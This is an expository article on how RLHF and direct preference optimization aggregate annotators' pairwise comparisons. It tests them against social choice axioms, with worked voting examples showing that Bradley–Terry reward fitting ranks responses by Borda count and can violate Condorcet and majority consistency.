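# RLHF and direct preference optimization tested against the axioms of social choice

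## Preference learning seen as a voting rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what a good output looks like. Early experiments trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the method famous. For language models, people mostly give their judgments by comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, uses the same kind of comparisons but doesn't first train a separate model to predict people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes such methods as preference fine-tuning, one of three kinds of training that developers now give a model after its initial training on text. The other two are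 instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Training combines comparisons from many people into one model. Where those people disagree, some procedure determines whose view prevails, whether or not anyone deliberately chose it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, has examined such procedures since the 1950s using axioms, which are conditions a reasonable procedure should meet. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) uses these axioms to compare preference training methods, some of which closely resemble voting rules.

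### From comparisons to a trained model

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 further prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine model-generated answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking supplied between 6 and 36. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, because more would have cost too much. Where the team measured agreement, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

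The second step fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, it puts the probability that a person prefers a at

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

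The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting then means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred, y⁻ for the one that the annotator rejected, and D for the dataset of all such triples (x, y⁺, y⁻). The reward-model loss is

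L(r) = −E log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where E stands for the average over D. A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred response already has a much higher reward. If the order is wrong, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the gap. The formula has no symbol for the annotator: two people who contradict each other enter it exactly as one person would who had changed his mind.

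In the third step, training adjusts the language model itself. Its policy, π(y | x), is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the new policy's own responses, and it is zero only if the two policies coincide. The positive number β sets the price of departure. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (Notation varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment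 From Social Choice Perspectives*, use β for the inverse quantity, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.)

DPO merges the second and third steps. The penalized objective has an exact solution that ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to put the policy where the reward used to stand. Their loss is

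L(π) = −E log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

The quantity β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] serves as the reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the current policy orders wrongly.

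A narrow vote can change the policy a great deal. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair of responses. Taken alone, that pair has its smallest loss at a reward gap of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the policy reaches this gap only when the odds of the first response against the second are about 58 times what they were under the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that with a weak penalty, slight differences in reward move a lot of probability, so mistakes in combining people's judgments that look minor in the reward may have large effects on the model.

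*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run with β = 0.1 and more than 100,000 preference pairs. It also shows how loosely the term "human feedback" is now used. For writing tasks, the developers built pairs from a reward model's scores of sampled responses. For instruction following, people constructed and labeled the pairs. For safety, the developers prompted the model to refuse and recorded the refusal as preferred to its ordinary answer, without anyone comparing the two.

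### Annotators as voters

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats annotators as voters and prompt-response pairs as candidates. The annotators' rankings or comparisons together form the preference profile, and sorting the candidates by fitted reward gives the collective ranking. An aggregation rule is any function from a preference profile to such a ranking, or to a reward function or policy. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that maximum-likelihood reward fitting meets this definition without modification.

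The voters can also be principles rather than people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model compares pairs of responses using them. The model's probability for each response then serves as the training label. Principles can conflict, as people can, and the labels combine them in some way.

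Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the main limits of the analogy. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks them all. An annotator sees only a handful of an unlimited number of possible responses, and the annotators may not resemble the population that will use the model. A reward model also has to score responses that no annotator saw. Dai and Fleisig separate two problems, extending known preferences to new responses and combining the preferences of different people, and they find that research on RLHF had worked almost exclusively on the first. Neglecting the second does little harm as long as annotators mostly agree.

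The choice of voting rule also does little harm if people disagree only by mistake. If there is one correct ranking and people sometimes misjudge it, their comparisons are noisy measurements of the same thing. The noise averages out as data accumulate, and many different rules reach the same answer. Ge and colleagues argue that alignment is often different, because people can legitimately disagree over values and priorities. In that case there is no correct ranking to recover. Fitting still produces a reward, which trades one group's priorities against another's at a rate determined by the loss function, and nobody chose the loss function for that purpose.

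It is hard to tell from agreement rates how much of the disagreement between labelers comes from differing values and how much is noise. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time, which is consistent with either explanation. Researchers on an earlier summarization project also agreed with one another 73% of the time, and summaries seem to leave less room for values to clash, so a fair part of the disagreement is probably noise. But Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that all of it was. They wrote that no one can train a system that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and that aligning to the average labeler may be undesirable where people disagree.

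When disagreement is genuine, different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates. Four voters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, four A ≻ C ≻ B, nine B ≻ C ≻ A, four C ≻ A ≻ B and two C ≻ B ≻ A. The Borda count gives each candidate two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the candidates two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest result, A over B, and ranks B first.

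### Five annotators and three responses

A smaller profile is enough to state the axioms. Three annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Each annotator has compared every pair once. Three of the five prefer a to b, the same three prefer a to c, and all five prefer b to c. The table gives these shares and two scores computed from them in the voting literature.

| Candidate | Share against a | Share against b | Share against c | Borda count | Copeland score |
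|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

The Borda count of a candidate is the sum of its shares against all the others. With complete rankings, this equals the candidate's points under the system used in the 23-voter election, divided by the number of voters. Here b collects 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points from five voters, so its Borda count is 7/5 = 1.4. The Copeland score is the number of other candidates that a candidate beats by majority. Copeland's rule is a C1 rule, which means that it uses only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. The Borda count also depends on the size of each win.

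Borda puts b first and Copeland puts a first. The Borda count ranks b higher because no annotator ranks b last, while two rank a last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states more generally that the Borda count favors consensus candidates and can give too little weight to an intense majority preference when another option has broad second-choice support. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants from a collective decision.

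No reward function reproduces the shares in the table under the Bradley–Terry model, so any fit to these votes is a compromise among them. A share of 0.6 for a over b requires a's reward to be 0.41 higher than b's, and the same share for a over c requires the same gap. Then b and c must have equal rewards, and the model predicts an even split between them, but all five annotators prefer b.

### The axioms

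*Pareto optimality* (PO), the weakest of the axioms, requires the output to rank one candidate above another if every annotator prefers it. All five annotators prefer b to c, so an output that ranks c above b violates PO. According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method satisfies PO in the classical setting, which makes violating it more serious than violating most other axioms. Real datasets leave many pairs uncompared, and Xiao and colleagues count only the comparisons that exist, so one annotator's preference can count as unanimous. For rules whose output is a policy, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires that the unanimously preferred response receive at least as much probability as the other. This is less strict than the ranking version, which does not allow ties.

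*Majority consistency* requires that a candidate ranked first by more than half of the annotators also come first in the output. Three of the five annotators rank *a* first, so a rule with this property ranks *a* first too. Dai and Fleisig doubt that the axiom carries over to reward models, which are meant to score many responses rather than elect one. Ge and colleagues address this by ranking the candidates by reward and testing which comes first.

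A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that a majority prefers to each other candidate, and a *Condorcet-consistent* rule ranks it first whenever there is one. In the example, a wins both its contests by 0.6 to 0.4 and is the Condorcet winner. A candidate that more than half of the annotators rank first is always a Condorcet winner, but a candidate can also be one with far fewer first places. If two annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, two rank c ≻ b ≻ a and one ranks b ≻ a ≻ c, then b beats both a and c by three votes to two, although only one annotator ranks it first. There may also be no Condorcet winner. If a third of the annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, a third b ≻ c ≻ a and a third c ≻ a ≻ b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds b to c and two thirds c to a. No reward function agrees with all three majorities, because rewards are numbers and cannot form a cycle.

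Dai and Fleisig propose a version of Condorcet consistency for reward models that averages the annotators' reward differences. It is not equivalent to the requirement of the same name in the voting literature, which counts how many voters prefer one option to another. With an average, a few annotators with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

*Pairwise majority consistency* (PMC) extends the Condorcet idea from the winner to the whole ranking. If the majority preferences on all pairs are consistent with a single ranking, the output must be that ranking. In the example, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, so the PMC ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. If the permitted class of reward functions is narrow, it may contain none that produces the PMC ranking. Ge and colleagues therefore apply the axiom only where the ranking is feasible, meaning that some reward function in the class produces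 it.

Neither PMC nor Condorcet consistency implies the other. A rule that returned a ≻ c ≻ b in the example would put the Condorcet winner first but fail PMC. Conversely, suppose a fourth candidate d beats a, b and c, and those three beat one another in a cycle. The majorities then form no ranking, so PMC imposes nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires d to be first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows that this difference affects reward models. One of its procedures always yields rewards that satisfy PO and PMC, but on a profile with four candidates those rewards fail to put the Condorcet winner first.

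*Monotonicity* means that extra support never hurts a response. If a rule ranks a first in the example, and one of the two annotators with b ≻ c ≻ a switches to b ≻ a ≻ c, then a must stay first. Ge and colleagues call this version, which covers only the top candidate, winner monotonicity. The version for policies in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* covers every response. If a response rises in someone's ranking and nothing else changes, its probability must not fall.

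*Anonymity* means that the output depends only on the votes, not on who cast them. If one of the three annotators with a ≻ b ≻ c swaps ballots with one of the other two, the profile still contains the same five ballots, so the output must not change.

*Independence of clones* protects the result against near-copies. If a response b′ gives the same answer as b in slightly different words, and every annotator ranks it right next to b, adding b′ must not change the order of a, b and c. Clones are an occasional problem in political elections, but language models produce them constantly. Halpern and colleagues explain that sampled responses cluster around a few substantive answers, and that the number of paraphrases of each reflects the sampling and filtering as much as anybody's preferences.

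*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the collective order of a and b depend only on how the annotators order a and b. If both annotators with b ≻ c ≻ a change to b ≻ a ≻ c, every annotator still orders a and b as before, so IIA requires their collective order to stay the same. The Borda count violates IIA here because a rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and overtakes b, which stays at 1.4, even though the two annotators changed only their order of a and c.

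Borda is not unusual in failing IIA. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, a rule that accepts every possible profile, always returns a consistent ranking and satisfies both PO and IIA must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's strict preferences prevail whatever the others want. A dictatorship violates anonymity, so no rule of that kind passes every test on the list. Conitzer and colleagues report that the field usually responds by relaxing IIA. Since every voting rule anyone would want to use fails IIA, failing it is not a special fault in a method of preference training, but failing PO is.

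## Voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators

Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which people applied to voting long before language models existed. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) distinguishes two views of voting: as a compromise among people who want different things, and as a way to recover a truth that each voter judges imperfectly. Maximum likelihood estimation fits the second view, and the voting rule it yields depends on the kinds of errors voters make.

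### Condorcet's model and the Kemeny rule

The Marquis de Condorcet proposed a model of those errors in 1785. It assumes that the candidates have a correct ranking and that a voter who compares two of them gets their order right with probability p > 1/2. The same p holds for every voter and every pair, and the errors are independent. These errors can produce a cyclic ballot, in which case the modern version, known as Mallows' model, discards the ballot and draws another.

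Of the five annotators in the earlier example, three ranked a ≻ b ≻ c and two ranked b ≻ c ≻ a. If a ≻ b ≻ c is correct, the first three made no errors and the other two made two each, by putting b and c above a. That is 4 errors in 15 comparisons, so the probability of these ballots is proportional to p¹¹(1 − p)⁴. The constant of proportionality accounts for discarded ballots and is the same whichever ranking is correct. In general, a ranking that disagrees with the ballots d times has a likelihood proportional to p¹⁵⁻ᵈ(1 − p)ᵈ. Each further disagreement multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/p, which is less than 1, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements has the highest likelihood, whatever the exact value of p.

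| Supposed correct ranking | Disagreements on a, b | On a, c | On b, c | Total | Likelihood at p = 0.6, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.44 |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.13 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.09 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 0.06 |

The Kemeny rule, proposed by John Kemeny in 1959, picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements. Condorcet had worked out how to find the most likely ranking only for two and three candidates. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that his approach extends to any number of candidates and yields the Kemeny rule. The rule satisfies PMC because, if the majorities form a ranking, that ranking disagrees only with the minority on every pair, so no other ranking can have fewer disagreements.

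The assumption that p exceeds 1/2 is essential. At p = 0.4, each disagreement would make a ranking more likely, and the estimate would be c ≻ b ≻ a, which puts c above b even though all five annotators prefer b to c. Nobody would adopt such a model, but its likelihood is valid. Maximizing a likelihood therefore does not guarantee Pareto optimality. The Kemeny rule satisfies it because of what the model assumes about voters.

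### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

Condorcet also argued that the Condorcet winner is the candidate most likely to be best. Young found that this is not always true. In the example, if all six rankings are equally probable beforehand, the chance that a candidate is best is proportional to the sum of the likelihoods of the two rankings that put it first. At p = 0.6, the Condorcet winner, a, leads b by 47.4% to 46.5%. At p = 0.55, b leads a by 44% to 40%. b overtakes a when p falls below about 0.594.

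The Borda count explains the switch. When p is barely above 1/2, every disagreement lowers the likelihood by nearly the same small amount, so the winner is the candidate with the fewest disagreements on average over all rankings that put that candidate on top. The average is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 for a and (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 for b, so b wins. The order of the remaining candidates averages out, leaving only the pairwise votes against the top candidate, and the Borda winner has the fewest of those. For p close to 1, Drissi and Truchon's *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports Young's answer as the candidate whose weakest pairwise result is strongest. That candidate is a, which gets at least three votes in every pairwise comparison, while b gets only two against a.

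Borda is the better rule for finding the single best candidate when voters are only slightly more accurate than chance, but annotators are probably more accurate than that. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if all the disagreement among the InstructGPT contractors were error of Condorcet's kind, their agreement rate of 72.6% would put p, the probability that a contractor is right, at about 0.84.

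### Which rules are estimators

Conitzer and Sandholm started from familiar rules and asked whether any noise model would justify them, rather than deriving a rule from a noise model. They required voters to err independently and with the same probabilities. Without independence, any rule could be justified by a noise model that gives probability zero to every set of ballots on which the rule would return a wrong result.

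Their test follows from independence, which makes the likelihood of two combined electorates the product of their separate likelihoods. If the same outcome maximizes the likelihood for each electorate, it also maximizes the product. A rule that gives the same outcome for both electorates but a different one when they merge is therefore not a maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model.

Instant runoff fails this test as a way of choosing a winner. In a first electorate of 13, six voters rank b ≻ a ≻ c, four rank a ≻ b ≻ c and three rank c ≻ a ≻ b. Candidate c drops out, its three votes pass to a, and a beats b by 7 to 6. A second electorate has the same ballots with b and c swapped, so a beats c by 7 to 6. When the two electorates are combined, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a drops out first, although 17 of the 26 voters prefer it to b and 17 prefer it to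 c.

Instant runoff is consistent when the outcome is a whole ranking. If two electorates produce the same ranking, the combined electorate produces it too, because both eliminate candidates in the same order and adding their counts preserves that order. Conitzer and Sandholm found a noise model that makes instant runoff a maximum likelihood estimator of the ranking, but some of the model's probabilities must be vastly smaller than others. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia later proved in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single model works if the number of voters has no upper limit.

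Copeland's rule, ranked pairs, maximin (which ranks candidates by their worst pairwise result) and Bucklin (which ranks them by how far down the ballots one must go before a majority has included them) are not maximum likelihood estimators of either the winner or the ranking. Scoring rules, which award fixed points for each position on a ballot, are estimators of both. With three candidates, Borda is the estimator of the winner if ballots that place the correct winner first, second and third have probabilities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The likelihoods of a, b and c in the running example are then proportional to 2⁶, 2⁷ and 2², where the exponents are their Borda points.

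This approach conflicts with majority axioms when the goal is to pick a single winner. If the noise treats all candidates alike, the probability of a ballot can depend only on where it places the correct winner. The log-likelihood of a candidate is then a sum of points for the position each ballot gives that candidate, so every such estimator is a scoring rule. No scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent, a result that Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah credit to Peter Fishburn in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2015). The conflict disappears when the estimator outputs a ranking. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia showed that the ranking estimators that treat candidates alike are exactly the rules under which each ballot awards points to every possible ranking and the highest total wins. Kemeny's rule has this form, with one point for each pair of candidates on which the ballot and the ranking agree.

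### From a fixed error rate to utilities

Condorcet's model gives voters the same probability p of ordering two candidates correctly, whether the choice is close or obvious. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) criticizes the model for ignoring how strong a preference is. Drissi and Truchon make a small repair by letting p rise with the distance between the two candidates in the correct ranking.

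Even this repair can change the winner. Suppose annotators order neighboring candidates correctly with probability 0.6 and the top and bottom candidates correctly with a higher probability. Once the latter exceeds about 0.65, the most likely ranking in the example changes from a ≻ b ≻ c to b ≻ a ≻ c, because all five annotators prefer b to c and their agreement is most likely if b and c are far apart. The estimate then violates both PMC and Condorcet consistency. Drissi and Truchon report that, in general, their rule satisfies Pareto optimality but not Condorcet consistency, and that its ranking can change with the assumed probabilities.

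Random utility models give each candidate a true numerical utility instead of a position in a ranking. A voter perceives each utility with a random error and prefers whichever candidate seems better at that moment. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses normally distributed errors. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. The two models give similar results for most vote shares. For example, raising a candidate's share against a rival from 60% to 90% requires a utility gap 5.4 times as large under Bradley–Terry and 5.1 times as large under Thurstone.

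Both models assume that all voters share the same true utilities. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) explicitly adopts the resulting goal of learning a function that predicts comparisons under the true utility, without the noise. That goal is right if the noise consists of mistakes, but if it consists of other people's considered preferences, the goal requires leaving those preferences out.

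### Rules that survive a wrong noise model

Since each noise model has its own estimator, a critic who favors axioms could object that choosing a noise model merely replaces choosing a voting rule. Caragiannis and colleagues relax the requirement that a rule be the maximum likelihood estimator. They ask how many votes a rule needs to find the correct ranking with high probability, and whether it converges on that ranking as the number of votes grows without limit.

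Under Condorcet's model, no rule needs fewer votes than Kemeny's with random tie-breaking. Every rule that satisfies PMC comes close, with a number of votes that grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Plurality needs exponentially many, because it counts only first places, which reveal almost nothing about candidates near the bottom. With 50 candidates and p = 0.6, the paper's argument implies that plurality needs at least 35 million votes to find the whole ranking with probability 75%, while fewer than 500 are enough for any rule that satisfies PMC. Borda falls in between, and the number of votes guaranteed to be enough for it grows polynomially.

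With unlimited votes, the choice of rule matters much less. Caragiannis and colleagues consider all noise models in which a ballot becomes less probable the further it is from the correct ranking. Under three common measures of distance, one of which counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree, every rule that satisfies PMC recovers the correct ranking, as does every rule in a second family, which includes all scoring rules. With three alternatives, for example, a rule in the second family must return a ≻ b ≻ c whenever a appears more often than b, and b more often than c, both in first place and in the top two places.

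No rule belongs to both families. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this with 11 ballots: four a ≻ b ≻ c, two b ≻ a ≻ c, three b ≻ c ≻ a and two c ≻ a ≻ b. Majorities of six to five prefer a to b and a to c, and nine voters prefer b to c, so PMC requires a ≻ b ≻ c. But five ballots rank b first and four rank a first, while nine place b in the top two and eight place a there, so every scoring rule that gives each position more points than the next puts b first. This conflict could arise by chance in a small sample, but if the same proportions persisted among thousands of annotators, none of these noise models could account for them.

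All of this still depends on independent errors. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) studies how to design rules whose estimate changes little even if a large group of voters colludes. Annotators who work from the same instructions could share an error without colluding, and adding more such annotators would not average it out.

### When there is no correct ranking

Suppose now that the five annotators report their true preferences. Condorcet's model still treats four of their comparisons as errors, all from the two people who prefer b ≻ c ≻ a. More data makes this worse. At p = 0.6, five ballots make a ≻ b ≻ c 1.5 times as likely as b ≻ a ≻ c. With fifty ballots in the same proportions the factor is 58, and with five hundred it exceeds 10¹⁷. Under the model, a ≻ b ≻ c becomes practically certain, even though two fifths of the annotators still reject it.

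Sometimes the data would expose the mistake. If five hundred people vote unanimously on one pair and split 60 to 40 on two others, no single p fits all three results. But an error rate of 40% fits a lone 60 to 40 split perfectly, and where only one person judges each pair, as for most InstructGPT comparisons, the data can't show a split at all.

Maximum likelihood estimation is guaranteed to recover the truth, given enough suitable data, if its noise model is right. Little of that guarantee remains if annotators truly differ in their preferences. When ballots are independent and share an error model, the rule is anonymous, because the likelihood is a product of ballot probabilities and their order doesn't matter. Merging two electorates that agree on a result also leaves that result unchanged. Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency (PMC) and Condorcet consistency need separate proofs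 for each model.

There is still a good case for estimation. Many questions put to annotators have right answers, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a summary misstates its source. For these questions, a rule that satisfies majority axioms is useful only insofar as it is accurate. Developers can also use estimation to work out how many votes to collect, and they can check its stated assumptions against data. They can't get this guidance from axioms, which often leave the choice of rule open because natural combinations of them are impossible to satisfy together. The two approaches sometimes support the same rule, as they do with Kemeny's.

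The estimation view also applies when voters want different things. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximizes the voters' total utility, for some assignment of utilities to ballots, if and only if it is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model. An estimator is therefore also a compromise between their interests, but its utilities come from the noise model rather than from asking the voters. Under the Borda model above, moving a candidate from second place to first on any ballot doubles that candidate's likelihood, whether the voter finds the two candidates nearly equal or one of them unacceptable.

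## What Bradley–Terry does when every response has its own reward

If training can set each response's reward separately and every annotator has compared every pair once, Bradley–Terry combines the annotators' preferences by ranking the responses by their Borda counts. No practical reward model can set rewards separately, because a network computes them from text and changing one response's reward changes others. But if an axiom fails even when rewards can be set separately, the likelihood is the cause, and a more flexible network would not make the axiom hold.

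### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Take one prompt and m candidate responses with rewards r₁, …, r_m, each a free number. Let w_ij be the number of comparisons in which an annotator preferred i to j, and let n_ij = w_ij + w_ji be the number of comparisons between the two. The log-likelihood of the data is

ℓ(r) = Σ w_ij log σ(r_i − r_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, this is the reward-model loss.

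A change in r_i affects only the comparisons that involve i. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so each comparison that i won against j adds 1 − σ(r_i − r_j) to the slope, and each one that it lost subtracts σ(r_i − r_j). The total is

∂ℓ/∂r_i = Σ_j w_ij − Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

At the maximum this slope is zero for every candidate, which gives the first-order condition:

Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

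The left side is the number of comparisons that candidate i won, and the right side is the number that the fitted model predicts it would win. Maximum likelihood therefore matches each candidate's total wins, but it need not match the result of any single pair. If a candidate has only one opponent, its total is the result of that pair, so a 60 to 40 split gives exactly the gap of 0.41. With more opponents, the fit can predict too few wins against one and too many against another, as long as the errors cancel.

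The log-likelihood is concave, so any rewards that satisfy the condition maximize it. If the comparisons link all the candidates, these rewards are unique up to an added constant, so any one of them can be set to zero.

### From the condition to the Borda count

With complete data from n annotators, n_ij = n for every pair. Dividing the first-order condition by n turns the left side into i's Borda count, B(i):

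B(i) = Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j).

Now add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(r_i − r_i) = σ(0) = 1/2, the extra half on the right is the term that the sum left out, the one in which i meets itself. The sum then covers all m candidates:

B(i) + 1/2 = G(r_i), where G(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j).

The function G is the same for every candidate, and it is strictly increasing because each of its terms is. So a candidate with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward, and candidates with equal Borda counts must have equal rewards, which proves the theorem. The proof would fail if annotators compared some pairs more often than others, because each candidate would then have its own G. It would also fail if rewards depended on shared features, because training could not bring each candidate's slope to zero separately.

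The proof assumes that some finite rewards maximize the likelihood, but sometimes none do. If every annotator ranks a first, a wins all its comparisons, but the model predicts fewer wins for any finite reward, so the likelihood keeps rising as a's reward grows. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of t to G(t), which remains the same increasing function for every candidate, so the rewards still rank candidates by Borda count, however strong the penalty.

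This result is older than RLHF. According to *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to evaluate tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formulated it independently in 1952. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* credits the equivalence with Borda to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) and the RLHF version to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023).

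The RLHF version doesn't need each annotator to compare every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and they let each choice depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that influences the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of judgment, and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one. The fitted rewards rank the responses by their average probability of winning across these contexts. The "voters" in this Borda count can thus be different people, two sets of instructions, or one person on different days.

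### The fitted rewards for the five annotators

In the running example, three annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. The Borda points are 7 for b, 6 for a and 2 for c, so the theorem gives the order b ≻ a ≻ c. Setting c's reward to zero and solving the first-order condition then gives the rewards.

| Candidate | Fitted reward | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Total, observed and predicted |
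|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.55 | 2 over a, 5 over c | 2.88 over a, 4.12 over c | 7 |
| a | 1.24 | 3 over b, 3 over c | 2.12 over b, 3.88 over c | 6 |
| c | 0 | 2 over a, 0 over b | 1.12 over a, 0.88 over b | 2 |

The model matches each response's total votes but gets the count for every pair wrong by 0.88 votes. It predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, when 60% prefer a to b.

Maximum likelihood gives b a higher reward than a because the unanimous vote for b over c outweighs the narrow vote for a over b. If a and b had the same reward, the best common value would be 1.39, at which each beats c four times in five. The model would then predict 6.5 wins for each, 2.5 against the other and 4 against c. But b has 7 wins and a has 6, so the likelihood rises if b's reward goes up and a's goes down.

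Majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and PMC all fail here, because all three require a to come first and the output is b ≻ a ≻ c. Every annotator has compared every pair, so missing data can't be the cause. Five hundred annotators in the same proportions would give the same fit, because the rewards depend only on the shares. With the penalty β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.305 makes the odds of b against a about 21 times higher under the optimal policy than under the reference policy.

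Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to preferences that don't conform to the Bradley–Terry model. If the shares did conform, the fitted model would reproduce them exactly, so the majority's choice in every pair would have the higher reward and all three majority axioms would hold. The shares 0.6, 0.6 and 1 don't conform, even though they contain no cycle.

Suppose there are three candidates, and majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Let p, q and s be the amounts by which these majority shares exceed one half. The Borda counts are 1 + p + q for a and 1 − p + s for b, so b overtakes a exactly when s > 2p + q. In the example, s is 0.5 and 2p + q is 0.3. The risk that b overtakes a is therefore greatest when annotators only narrowly prefer a to each of the others but largely agree that b is better than c. By the same reasoning, c overtakes b when p > q + 2s.

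### What holds for every random utility model

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) asked which axioms maximum likelihood satisfies for a class of models. In this class, every candidate x has a utility β_x, and x beats y with probability F(β_x − β_y). F must never decrease, must approach 0 at −∞ and 1 at +∞, and must satisfy F(t) + F(−t) = 1. The logistic function gives Bradley–Terry, and the normal distribution function gives Thurstone's model. Some of the theorems also require log F to be strictly concave, which means that equal increases in β_x − β_y add less and less to the log-likelihood of an observed win for x over y.

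Noothigattu and colleagues take one of their motivating cases from a study by Freedman and colleagues, who asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. Freedman's team pooled the answers, fitted one Bradley–Terry model and used the resulting ranking to help set priorities in a kidney exchange algorithm. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that pooling answers this way partly undermines the reason for using the model, which makes it more important to check the ranking against axioms.

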